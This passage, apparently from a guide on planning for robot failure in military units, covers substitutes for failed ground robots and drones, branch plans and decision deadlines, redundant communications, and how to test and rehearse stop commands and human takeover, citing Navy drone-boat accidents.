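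It is better to list jobs than robots. The squad needs something to keep the defenders' heads down while it crosses the yard, and a mortar or a machine-gun team might do that as well as a vehicle. For the farm, the list could look like this:

| Job | Robots that do it | Substitute | What the substitute costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the ground beyond the ridge | Larger reconnaissance drone | A small camera drone | Shorter range, and a four-legged robot loses its operator |
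| Covering fire on the farmhouse | Two of the three gun vehicles | Mortars and smoke, then a machine-gun team from the next platoon | 15 minutes until the team arrives |
| Go through the doors first | A four-legged robot | Soldiers, after a drone has looked through the windows | Soldiers meet the enemy first |
| Stop an armoured vehicle | Loitering munitions | A shoulder-fired anti-tank weapon | A soldier has to get within sight of the vehicle |
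| Relay orders over the ridge | Relay drone | Operators move up to the crest | The enemy can see them |
| Bring up ammunition | Supply robot | Wait for dark and carry it | The squad has to fire less |

Another robot is usually the quickest substitute if it doesn't already have a job. Here, replacing the larger drone makes it harder to enter the buildings.

Artillery poses a similar problem because the U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023), a field manual, includes the rule "Never place artillery in reserve." The guns will therefore already be supporting another unit, and the plan has to specify which unit would lose that support to the platoon. Mortars also have to stop firing before the squad gets close to the house, while a gun vehicle off to one side can keep firing.

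Delay works if the platoon uses the time to fix something, such as by spending ten minutes changing batteries. It is a poor choice if the platoon is only hoping the link will come back. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) warns that the enemy can use a pause too, and may end up better off. The remaining choice is to give up part of the task, perhaps by taking the barn and leaving the farmhouse for another day.

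The U.S. Army manual also tells supply planners to make sure they can support any branch plan. If mortars replace the gun vehicles, somebody has to bring up more mortar rounds. If a supply robot on the same radio network as the gun vehicles delivers those rounds, one jammer could stop both the vehicles and the mortars.

For some jobs, there is no good substitute for a robot. Before the Bizon robot fetched the wounded soldier near Pokrovsk, commanders had judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, according to War on the Rocks. If the robot had failed, they could have sent another robot or left the soldier where he was.

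A whole brigade could end up in the same position. The Army Science Board's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems of Systems Architecture* (2017) proposed a 25-ton robot tank for brigades that ride in lighter Stryker vehicles and lacked a means of beating massed armour. A brigade that came to depend on these robots would have no crewed tanks to send in their place, so its plan would have to rely on outside help or on avoiding enemy tanks.

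### Turn each substitute into a branch plan

A branch plan is a prepared change to the operation, used if a stated condition arises. In NATO doctrine, a branch covers "what if?" within one phase of an operation, and a sequel covers "what's next?" after that phase. The platoon needs a branch in case the gun vehicles fail while the squad is at the wall. It also needs a sequel, such as holding the farm instead of pushing on to the village, in case it takes the farm but has only four robots left.

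From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022), an article for army staffs, suggests looking for branches among the plan's key assumptions. "Two gun vehicles will be able to fire" is one such assumption. The article adds that staffs often skip this work because it takes time, which causes them problems during the operation.

The trigger has to be something a person can observe. "If the vehicles are struggling" is no use, because the driver and the squad leader will disagree about it. A branch for the yard might read:

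"If fewer than two gun vehicles pass the turret check when the lead squad reaches the wall, the squad stays behind the wall. Mortars fire smoke, and the machine-gun team moves to the orchard. The platoon leader decides, or the section leader does if the platoon leader does not answer within 20 seconds."

The last two sentences follow the authority table, which should give the same names. Not every trigger needs the platoon leader's decision, though. From the Green Notebook recommends delegating the ones the commander is comfortable handing over. A section leader could replace one camera drone with another without asking, but the decision to send soldiers to do a robot's job under fire should stay with the commander.

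The decision point is the time or event by which the commander has to choose. NATO suggests a table that links each decision to its earliest and latest times, and to the facts the commander needs about enemy and friendly forces. NATO's example is about moving a supply base, and one of the conditions in it has lasted more than two weeks. A platoon can use the same table, even though it has minutes to decide.

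Units do not always draw up a fallback plan. Engineer (2014), the US Army engineers' magazine, lists as one planning fault that units left the decision points for a breach, the opening of a path through obstacles, off the chart meant to show them. Robots did none of the work then. They add more things that can fail, and so more decisions that planners can leave out.

### A lane at 06:00

Suppose a company has to cross a minefield at 06:00, and robots are to open the lane. Twelve set out and the job needs eight. If they can't do it, a squad of nine engineers will, and the squad needs 10 minutes for orders and 25 to reach the minefield:

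06:00 − 25 minutes − 10 minutes = 05:25

So the company commander has to choose by 05:25, without knowing how many robots will be working at 06:00.

The US Army is testing robots for this kind of task. At Fort Bragg in August 2026, soldiers drew digital routes and sent autonomous trucks down them to open lanes (Allums, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*). One of the robots carried a line charge, a rope of explosives that a rocket pulls across the obstacle. An earlier model went to Ukraine with no protection from drones (Roaten, *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*). The newer set has four trucks, two of which carry shotgun turrets to shoot down drones. A real plan would therefore need a separate minimum for each kind of robot. The example treats all twelve as alike to keep the arithmetic short.

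The robots leave at 04:40. By 05:25 three have dropped out and nine still work. Having one more than the eight needed isn't enough reason to leave the squad where it is, because the group has lost a quarter of its robots in 45 minutes. If losses continue at that rate, each remaining robot has about an 80% chance of lasting the next 35 minutes, and there is only a 44% chance that at least eight of the nine will.

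| Robots working at 05:25 | Chance of at least 8 at 06:00, if each has an 80% chance | The same, if each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 93% | Over 99% |
| 11 | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 68% | 93% |
| 9 | 44% | 77% |
| 8 | 17% | 43% |

A trigger of "fewer than eight at 05:25" would therefore come much too late. To set a better one, the commander has to compare two kinds of harm. If a company stuck in front of the minefield would be four times as bad as exposing the squad unnecessarily, the squad should go whenever the risk that the robots fall short is above one in five. At exactly one in five, the expected harms are equal, because the harm that is four times as bad is a quarter as likely. At the 80% rate, that means sending the squad if ten or fewer robots work, and at the 90% rate, if nine or fewer do, so with nine left it should go at either rate. The factor of four is a judgement, and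 a commander who writes it down the evening before will probably judge better than one who chooses it at 05:25.

If the commander decides too early, at 04:50, the squad arrives at 05:25 and spends 35 minutes near the minefield within reach of enemy drones. The robots were supposed to keep the squad out of that danger. The squad may also give away where the attack is coming, and the commander will have sent it before most of the robot losses that would justify doing so.

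Deciding too late is worse here. If the commander waits until 05:40 for a clearer picture, the squad arrives at 06:15. By then, the smoke that artillery laid for 06:00 may have blown away, and a hundred soldiers will have waited in the open for 15 minutes. If the commander waits until 06:00 to see whether the robots manage it, the squad arrives 35 minutes late. The U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2022) tells commanders to be comfortable with some uncertainty and cautions them about delaying action while seeking perfect understanding.

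The commander can also move the deadline. Briefing the squad at 05:00 has almost no downside and saves the 10 minutes for orders later, so the deadline becomes 05:35. If the squad then waits in a covered spot 10 minutes from the minefield, it becomes 05:50. Having nine robots at 05:50 is much better than having nine at 05:25, because they have to last only 10 more minutes. The chance of having eight at 06:00 is then about 90%. But the squad has to wait closer to the enemy and can't do anything else in the meantime.

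Checking twelve robots at 15 seconds each takes three minutes, so the count has to begin by 05:22 for a decision at 05:25.

Even a squad that arrives on time may not get through. Military Times' *How the Army plans to remove soldiers from the deadly breach* (2024) quotes a sergeant major as saying that Army engineers plan to start five lanes to be sure of one, so a division that needs three starts 15. Five independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success if each has about a 45% chance. Starting five lanes also forces the enemy to spread its fire. A company with one lane, one set of robots and one squad behind them is taking a large risk whether robots or soldiers do the work, and its plan should include which neighbour's lane it will use if both fail.

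The robots have to be still before the squad enters the lane, because one that restarts could drive into the engineers. A robot that broke down there may also have a live charge. The branch plan should start with the order for the whole formation to halt and hold fire, and the squad should keep well away from any robot that has not confirmed the order.

### Getting the order through

The jamming that stops the robots may also block the order to the squad. PACE planning deals with this by listing four ways to communicate, in the order people should try them: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. MITRE's *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) defines the primary as the best and intended method, and the alternate as another common but less good one. The contingency may be slower or less convenient but still works. The emergency method is a last resort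 that may delay the operation.

The Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025) gives a military example, with a separate list of methods for each task. To share what scouts have seen, a unit first uses a digital map over a radio network. If that fails, a cheap drone carries the map file across. The third method is short text messages by mobile network or satellite, and the last is a map overlay drawn by hand. For artillery requests, the emergency method is a paper card carried by a runner, and a tiny drone blinks once if the position is within 50 metres and twice for "no-go". The card also has what amounts to a branch plan, in which the unit goes back to voice and paper if positions drift by more than 100 metres, and it names the officers who can order that.

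The four methods must not depend on the same thing. Suppose the company commander can reach the squad by tablet, voice call, satellite phone and a chat program on the mobile network. If the tablet and the voice call use one Starlink terminal, the phone uses the same satellites, and the mobile mast connects through them too, an outage like Starlink's in July 2025 would cut off all four at once.

Power works the same way. If each of four independent methods fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If all four charge from one vehicle, and that vehicle has a one-in-twenty chance of being hit, the chance of losing everything is at least one in twenty, or 500 times as high. Guidance from the national laboratory PNNL is that backups should withstand whatever knocks out the primary. MITRE adds that a cyber-attack can spread from one network to others that depend on it. A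 planner can check for shared dependencies by listing what each method needs (satellite, battery, mast, tablet, login server), then crossing out one need at a time to see how many methods still work.

Slower methods also require an earlier decision. If the squad is 600 metres away and a runner covers 2 metres per second, the message takes 5 minutes. If the commander first spends a minute on each of the other three methods, the squad gets its order 8 minutes after the decision, so the commander has to decide by 05:17. It is simpler to send the runner at the same time as the first radio call.

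The plan should also specify what the squad does if it hears nothing. If it stays put, a jammer can stop both the robots and the squad meant to replace them. If it moves, a flat battery could send nine people towards a minefield where the robots are about to set off a charge. A reasonable compromise is for the squad to move at 05:25 unless told to stay, then wait at the last spot with cover until it sees a signal, such as a coloured flare.

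A robot can't read a note carried by a runner. Its communications plan might go from the main radio to a second frequency band and then to a relay drone, and the last step is the fallback behaviour already programmed into it. A runner can still press the stop switch on a vehicle, at some risk.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) advises organisations to keep a PACE plan as simple as possible and to practise it. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) blames poor backups for disasters ranging from the British radio failures at Arnhem in 1944 to a friendly-fire attack at Nasiriyah in 2003. Those events had other causes too, and the bulletin is arguing for modernising Army communications, but they do show that armies were losing all their communication methods at once long before they used robots.

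### What the experimental platoon learned

The Army's experimental robot platoon, the model for the example platoon, is the best public source on what such a unit needs to keep operating. Young and Winstead say its 18 soldiers are thought to be the minimum for an effective platoon. Four work in the headquarters, five run the aircraft and nine run the ground robots. The listed posts include no mechanic and no spare soldiers.

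Before the experiment, the Army had not decided how many soldiers each robot would need. In 2023 Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman, who led its combat vehicle modernisation team, said that one soldier might control several machines or several soldiers might operate one (Aliotta, 2023, *Future of human-machine integration must bring right mix of robotic elements*). In the experiment, staffing was closer to several soldiers per machine.

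Soldiers became proficient with all the robots in about a week and mastered them, including fault-finding, in about two. It is therefore practical to train nearby riflemen as spare operators, but only before the fighting starts. The soldiers had help learning from the manufacturers' representatives, who may not be there in a war.

Young and Winstead give little detail on batteries, but Ukrainian experience provides some. The robot that reportedly held a position for about 45 days needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. So about 22 times, either the robot left its position or somebody had to go to it. A Ukrainian army spokesperson told Small Wars Journal that there is never enough battery life or ammunition.

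Maintenance also requires people. Ukrainian brigades put workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions, the Modern War Institute reports, and these can repair robots within hours. US bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan shipped their robots back to Massachusetts for repair. The U.S. Army's manual on tactics calls for quick repairs near the front that restore only the functions a mission needs. This suits robots well, because a gun vehicle with a broken camera mast can still cover a road if its gun works. But repairs depend on parts, and Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* lists parts shortages among the problems in Ukraine, where most brigades still lack a specialised ground-robot unit.

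For communications, Young and Winstead wanted one more aircraft in the platoon, dedicated to linking operators to their ground robots. That link would be a second job on the planner's list, and it would need a replacement too. They also found that the soldiers behind the robots often opened fire too early, before the robots had drawn the enemy's first shots. The branch plan's triggers should therefore also apply to the riflemen, who should hold their fire until the robots are in contact or somebody declares that the robots have failed.

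### When commanders rely on robots too much

A branch plan cannot work without the people and equipment it relies on, and having robots makes it constantly tempting to cut both. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade wants to replace about 30% of its infantry with ground robots, according to The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*. If a company of 100 shrinks to 70 and its robots then stop working, each remaining soldier has 43% more ground to hold.

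The Modern War Institute reports that robots handle 90% of logistics in Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. If they stopped, whoever moves the other 10% would have to move ten times as much. One robot can carry about 200 kilograms, so replacing a single load would take ten soldiers, each adding 20 kilograms to what they already carry. They would have to use routes the brigade gave to robots because people were dying there.

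These Ukrainian units have good reason to use robots, because they are short of soldiers and the robots save lives every week. But a brigade that cuts its carriers and drivers has no one to take over if the robots fail, and it should record that its new branch plan is to live off stockpiles. If it has food and ammunition for three days, it has that long to get the robots working again.

The second danger is that a failed robot puts the people it was meant to protect at risk. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine who operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, writes for the Modern War Institute that the robot regularly lost its link behind buildings and in ditches. This was the most common reason his team's missions failed, and the team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. On another mission, Rivero spent nearly 40 minutes slowly driving the robot down a ravine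 while the rest of the team sat exposed. A person taking over from the robot therefore started late, in a place where the enemy had had plenty of time to notice the team.

Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that soldiers cannot risk evacuation on a robot that may lose its signal or break down, because either failure would leave the wounded person stranded under enemy drones. The planner should mark the points on the route that a stretcher party could reach. If long sections of the route are out of its reach, a second robot should be ready to follow.

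### Recover, disable or abandon

Each robot that stops leaves the platoon with a choice. It can recover the machine, disable it so that it is useless to the enemy, or abandon it. In an attack there is little time to think about this, so the order should contain a default for each kind:

| What has stopped | Default | Who goes |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle carrying a wounded soldier | Recover at once | Another robot, then a stretcher party |
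| A gun vehicle that the enemy could reach first | Disable | Nobody. The driver locks the gun and erases the keys by radio, and a drone destroys the vehicle if the enemy gets close |
| A breaching robot with a live charge | Leave it, keep clear and mark it on the map | Engineers, after the fight |
| A small camera drone in a tree | Abandon | Nobody |
| A supply vehicle behind the ridge | Recover after dark | A second vehicle with a tow rope |

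Disabling the robot by radio needs a working link, and the robot may have stopped because the link failed. The gun vehicle's own timer will erase its keys after 45 minutes, which may be too slow if enemy soldiers are 200 metres away. Whatever happens to the machine, the platoon should lock it out of the network straight away, which doesn't require a link to the robot.

Sending people to recover a robot is hard to justify for the robot's sake alone. If a recovery takes four soldiers and each runs a 5% risk of death or injury, the unit would average one casualty for every five robots. The Modern War Institute puts the price of one Ukrainian mine-clearing robot at about $20,000, so five would be worth about $100,000. Milwaukee Independent's *Ukraine races to field ground robots* reports Yuliia Trybushna of the Ukrainian firm NUMO Robotics as saying that it is better to lose four machines than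 one soldier. Her firm sells robots and so has an interest in this view, but the arithmetic supports it.

Ukrainian soldiers do go out to recover disabled robots, as the footage from the 25th Airborne Brigade showed, and they may have good reasons. The risk on a quiet night can be far below 5%, and a brigade short of robots may need this one to carry tomorrow's wounded. Towing with another robot would remove much of the risk, and UNITED24 Media has published a photograph of a ground robot pulling a truck out of a forest in training. The enemy may leave a disabled robot alone and watch it, hoping somebody comes for it. A recovery party should assume it is being watched and check the area from the air first.

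### Does a human reserve cancel the savings?

Critics of robot formations can fairly ask what the army has saved if nine engineers have to stand by in case the robots fail. It still pays, feeds and trains the engineers, and it has bought twelve robots as well.

Sending robots in first reduces the squad's exposure even if they sometimes fail. If the robots fall short in one attack out of five, the squad enters the minefield in 20 of 100 attacks instead of all 100. Waiting nearby is also risky, but much less so than clearing mines under fire. This is what the Army wanted from the start. Young and Winstead quote its slogan, "No blood for first contact", and its leaders' line that machines will not replace humans.

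Most attacks need a reserve anyway. The Army's tactics manual tells commanders to keep one when advancing towards an enemy they have not yet found, and to make it larger the less they know. A squad in that reserve can also replace the robots, as long as it isn't committed to another unit at the same time.

The operators are also an easily overlooked reserve. All 18 soldiers in the experimental platoon were infantry, so if the robots stop, the 14 who steer them can pick up their rifles and join the squads. That may not last, since Young and Winstead write that soldiers of any trade could fill the platoon. An army that fills it with technicians will probably get better operators but lose this reserve.

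The objection is right where the savings were supposed to come from a smaller force, because a brigade can't cut the squad from its rolls and also keep it in the branch plan. It could keep some of the people and move them to other work. The Modern War Institute suggests putting part of the manpower that robots free into repair teams near the front. That gets more robots back into the fight, but a repair team isn't trained to clear a minefield.

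Formations can share a reserve. If three formations each have a one-in-five chance of needing a squad, and they fail independently, one squad is enough 90% of the time and two are enough 99% of the time. The army then keeps 9 or 18 soldiers standing by instead of 27. But if all three use the same radios, one jammer could stop them all on the same morning, leaving one squad to open three lanes. Formations that share a weakness each need their own squad, or an order that sets which lane gets the shared one.

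## Test and rehearse the override and the fallback

Most of the numbers in the platoon's plan are still assumptions. Nobody has tested whether a driver can halt a gun vehicle in 10 seconds, whether all twelve robots stop on a group halt command, or whether the squad gets its order when the radios fail. The platoon has to test all three before the attack, and do it safely, because a crew can lose control of a robot during a test, as happened to the US Navy in the summer of 2025.

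### The Navy's drone boats

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing self-driving boats out of a California harbour for a test of autonomy software. One self-driving boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", a Navy spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. It accelerated past the support boat towing it and capsized that boat, throwing the captain into the water.

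The journalist Katrina Manson describes the next three minutes in *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The crews had left the drones' engines in neutral, and the autonomy software was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. When it came on, its settings required the drone to keep 80 metres from every other object. It presumably couldn't do that while roped to the towboat, and it swerved from side to side until the towboat turned over. The towboat's captain had no way to take control. The drone then turned back and sped towards the captain in the water. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third boat picked up the towboat's captain, who escaped serious injury.

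Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands, and made the boats display their mode prominently. The button should prevent the same mistake, but it would not by itself let a towboat captain stop a drone that had already started.

The following month, a drone boat stalled in another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix its software, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos and reported both accidents that August. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) notes that the moving boat appeared in the footage to continue on its course afterwards. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both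 accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The company said it stood behind its product's safety.

Reuters does not report whether anyone tried to stop the moving boat, and there seem to be no public stopping times for either accident. The collision shows that stopping one vessel can endanger others. Once the first boat had stalled, the boats around it needed an order to stop or go around it.

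In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 drone boats when the boats rejected commands and idled, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, although idling is a reasonable fallback for one boat in open water. A test of a stop command should therefore include getting the robots moving again.

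The Navy has kept buying drone vessels, ordering 30 medium-sized ones in September 2026 at about $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). Earlier that year, a smaller drone boat rescued a downed helicopter crew (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The rescue is a good argument for owning such boats, but it doesn't show how reliably they obey a stop command.

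### From the bench to an active opponent

The platoon should start with bench tests, where a failure can't hurt anyone. A gun vehicle stands on blocks with its wheels off the ground and its gun unloaded. A tester presses the halt key while the wheels turn and times how long they take to stop, then does the same with the hand-held switch and the group halt. The tester also sends orders that the vehicle should reject, such as an "advance" recorded the day before. Then the tester unplugs the radio, crashes the main computer and cuts the wire from the gunner's trigger. Each time, the onboard safety monitor should apply the brakes or keep the firing circuit open.

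The dock operator's mistake suggests another bench test. The tester sends every command in every state the vehicle can be in, including "parked" and "under tow", and writes down anything that moves. With 30 commands and 6 states, that is 180 tests, which take an hour and a half at half a minute each.

The next stage is simulation, in which the real control software drives a simulated vehicle over simulated terrain. Testers insert faults, such as position reports that arrive 30 seconds late, satellite signals that drift, or a link that returns for two seconds every nine minutes. Ten kinds of fault, inserted up to three at a time, give 175 different tests. That is too many for a training area, but a computer can run them overnight at four minutes each. Testers should also vary the timing of each fault, because the Fire Scout helicopter's lost-link routine seems to have failed when a command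 arrived at exactly the wrong moment.

A simulation is reliable only if its model of the world is accurate. If the simulated vehicle brakes in 6 metres and the real one needs 9 on wet grass, every simulated stop near the squad is too optimistic. Testers should first measure a few real stops and correct the model.

In field trials, the platoon drives the real vehicles over real ground, with dummies in the ditch and no live ammunition. A safety officer switches off the relay drone without warning, at times set in a sealed list. Drivers who expect a cut will watch for it, so their response times will leave out most of the time they normally need to notice a fault. A separate observer near each vehicle needs a stop switch that doesn't depend on anything under test, a safeguard the towboat captain did not have.

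In the last stage, the platoon repeats the trials at four in the morning with a crew that has been awake for 20 hours, while other soldiers jam the radios, broadcast false positions and try to use a captured tablet. These soldiers must be free to choose when to interfere, because an enemy will try to cut the link when the vehicles are closest to the squad. They should probably have robots too. The Defense Science Board recommended in 2012 that war games and exercises include adversaries' autonomous systems.

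The soldiers who will use the robots should help plan the tests and rehearsals, since they know which shortcuts crews take under pressure. In January 2026 GAO, the congressional watchdog, recommended that the Navy consistently involve warfighters in planning its ship tests, but the Navy did not agree.

### What to measure

The pass marks below are examples for the platoon.

| Measure | How to count it | Pass mark |
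|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the start of the fault until the vehicle stands still | Under 12 seconds in at least 95% of trials |
| Share of robots that obey | Robots that observers saw stop, out of all that should have | All of them, every time |
| Wrong stops | Stops when nothing was in danger, recorded beside the dangers nobody stopped | At most one stop in four, and no missed danger |
| Time to regain control | From the return of the signal until the robot carries out a new order | Under 2 minutes |
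| Task completed without robots | Rehearsals in which the soldiers finish the job after every robot has failed, and how late | Four in five, at most 35 minutes late |

Testers must measure time to stop from when the fault occurs. If they start the clock when the driver presses the key, the test measures only the link and the brakes, which account for 3 of the 20 seconds in the time budget.

Observers have to watch the robots, not the tablet, because a robot can confirm a stop order and keep rolling.

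Unnecessary stops are harder to judge. During a Navy exercise that ended in January 2024, four drone ships crossed the Pacific with crews aboard who could intervene. The captains disabled the ships 13 times, and fewer than half of those stops involved an actual concern, according to Shephard Media. Capt. Scot Searles, who managed the programme, said that human captains can be over-cautious. But an unnecessary stop in open water only wastes some time, while failing to stop when needed could sink someone's boat, so captains may be stopping about as often as they should even if only half their stops are needed. Stopping a gun vehicle under fire can be as dangerous as what the stop is meant to prevent, so the platoon should accept fewer unnecessary stops.

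The result also depends on how testers sort the interventions. DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea* (2024) reports 157 human interventions for the same exercise. The Navy set aside 109 as unrelated to autonomy, including cases where somebody aboard had to fix problems with communications and control systems. Of the 48 that were of concern, sensing and perception accounted for 17, mechanical and electrical faults for 11, manoeuvring decisions for 9, and weather and other causes for the rest. The smaller number is a fair measure of the autonomy software, but it understates the whole ship's need for intervention, because a ship without a crew has nobody aboard to fix communications and control problems.

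The ships also had more than 183 encounters with other vessels under the international rules for avoiding collisions. In over 80% of them, the ships did what everyone expected. The Navy judged their behavior inappropriate in 14, including one in which another vessel came out of an antenna's blind spot and the drone ship reacted more slowly than its captain wanted. In about 14 others, the ship obeyed the rules but surprised people. Testers should count surprises separately from failures, because crews who cannot predict a robot will stop it more often than they need to.

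### How many trials are enough

Suppose the halt key works in 100 trials out of 100. The true failure rate could still be about 3%. If the key failed 3% of the time, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so a run that good would be unusual but not astonishing. By convention, testers rule out only rates that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. They call this 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the highest rate p that they cannot rule out comes from

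(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and is roughly 3 divided by n.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, the platoon needs 473 trials in total instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%. It can't keep restarting the test until it gets 299 trials without a failure, because even a bad key would eventually pass by chance. A good key can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

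On the bench, 299 stops at half a minute each take two and a half hours. In the field, at ten minutes each, they take about 50 hours, so most units will only be able to show a failure rate below 5% or 10% there. A commander should know which figure came from the bench and which from the field. A result reported as "below 1% on the bench, below 10% in the field" is honest and useful for planning.

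Group halts need their own failure calculation. If each robot independently ignores one stop order in a hundred, the chance that at least one of twelve carries on is 11%. When the platoon runs 25 group halts with twelve robots, it tests 300 times for faults that strike one robot at a time, but only 25 times for a fault in the shared transmitter, which could still fail about 11% of the time.

The same calculation works for hours of operation. Naval News' *SAS 2024* quotes Searles as saying that the Navy's drone ships had run autonomously for 10,000 hours without a collision. At 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as one collision in about 3,300 hours, or two to three a year for a ship running continuously. Crews were also on board to intervene, and some of their interventions may have prevented collisions, so the figure cannot show how the ships would perform alone.

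These calculations are valid only if the trials resemble the operation. A hundred stops on a dry car park in daylight give a precise estimate of how the vehicle stops, but only for those conditions. They are also a poor guide to performance against a clever opponent, who looks for the one case in a thousand where the stop fails and causes it on purpose.

### Why old results stop counting

A software update can invalidate a good test record. If a programmer changes how the vehicle queues messages, the 299 clean stops were tests of a program the vehicle no longer runs. Even an intended improvement can fail. The YFQ-42, a prototype combat drone, crashed in April 2026 because of a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, the manufacturer's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

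After each update, the platoon should repeat the whole bench series overnight and then make fewer field stops. Twenty-nine stops without a failure would show a failure rate below 10%. The directive on autonomous weapons also calls for testing after changes. Retesting will take more work if the services follow GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), which favours developing naval robots in quick, repeated steps. The advice is sensible, but a unit that gets new software every two weeks needs a bench test it can run in a night.

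Current test policy may also be unsuited to software that learns. In May 2026, Tokuda (2026) proposed in *Amendment to H.R. 8800* that the Pentagon revise its policies on testing autonomous systems to cover generative AI, agentic AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

Test results are also less reliable on new ground. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon's test office could not assess how well Knifefish, an undersea drone, would perform in new places, because the office had tested it in waters much like those where its developers had trained the software that classifies objects. The drone ships had similar trouble in heavy rain, when their sensors registered waves and clouds as solid objects. If the platoon trained on gravel in summer and will attack over wet clay in November, it should at least measure the braking distance again and repeat some link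 cuts behind a hill like the one it has to cross.

Testing often falls short, even for large programmes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the same test office, judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons included equipment that differed from what units would receive, poor simulations, too little data and a lack of operational testing before early fielding. The evaluations covered all kinds of military systems, so the results for robots alone could be better or worse. Still, a commander who receives a robot with a test certificate should check which version the testers used and where they tested it.

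### People lose skills too

Operators who let a robot drive itself for months may find it hard to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

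The sixteen pilots were a small group, and they had far more experience than a rifleman with two weeks on a gun vehicle. But the result fits the pooled experiments on what happens when automation breaks down. It also suggests that a takeover drill in which the driver only steers round cones would miss the skills that fade. The instructor should first blank the map and make the driver work out where the vehicle is and who is in front of it.

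Practised crews can do a lot when equipment fails. White (2026) reported in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that one crew remotely flew its Reaper for nearly 10 minutes without engine power before a forced landing.

There is probably no single right interval between drills, but a unit can find its own. Suppose drivers halt the vehicle in 10 seconds one week after a drill, in 11 seconds after four weeks and in 14 after eight, and they have 12 seconds. They should then drill every four weeks. Until it has such figures, the platoon might start with:

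- a ten-minute takeover for each driver every week
- an unannounced link cut every month
- a full attack without any robots every three months
- all three after a major software update or a change of crew

Units will be most tempted to skip the drill they run without robots, because it takes a day and makes expensive equipment look unnecessary. But it is the only way to find out whether 14 robot operators can still work as infantry.

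### Scoring the commander's choice

Rehearsals should also test the commander, and the score should depend on what the commander could know at the decision point, not on the outcome. In the minefield example, nine robots still work at 05:25, and there is a 44% chance that at least eight will last until 06:00. A commander who keeps the engineers back will therefore succeed 44% of the time, and praising the decision in those cases would encourage commanders to take the same risk again.

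The assessor can judge how serious an error is by using the harms the commander wrote down the evening before. Leaving the company stuck at the minefield counts as 4, and exposing the squad unnecessarily counts as 1. With nine robots, the expected harm is 0.56 × 4, or about 2.2, for keeping the squad back and 0.44 for sending it, so keeping it back is a serious error. With eleven robots, the figures are about 0.6 for keeping it back and 0.8 for sending it, so the assessor should treat sending it as a small mistake.

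The assessor also records whether the commander decided by the deadline, had an accurate count of working robots, and got the order through to the squad. The robots should hold up in some rehearsals and fail in others, because if they fail every time, commanders will learn to send the squad without checking the count.

### Logs for the review

After an incident, investigators have to reconstruct what the robot did, what its operator saw and who sent which order. Finding an accidental message like the one from the dock requires a record that ties each command to its sender. For every robot, the logs should hold:

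- each message sent, received or rejected, with the sender, the time and the strength of the link
- the mode of each function, such as "driving automatic, gun locked", and every change of mode
- the robot's position, its possible error, and its speed
- what the operator's screen showed, including how old the information was
- the sensor images behind any choice of target, and who approved it
- every command that the safety monitor blocked
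- the versions of the software, map and settings

The tablet's and the vehicle's clocks must agree. If the tablet's runs 3 seconds ahead, nobody can tell whether the driver pressed "halt" before or after the vehicle turned towards the ditch. Both the robot and the control station should keep a copy of the log, because the enemy may capture or destroy either one. Video at 2 megabits per second takes up 3.6 gigabytes in four hours, so a memory card can hold a whole attack. Getting the card back may be harder, so the robot should send a short summary by radio whenever it has a link.

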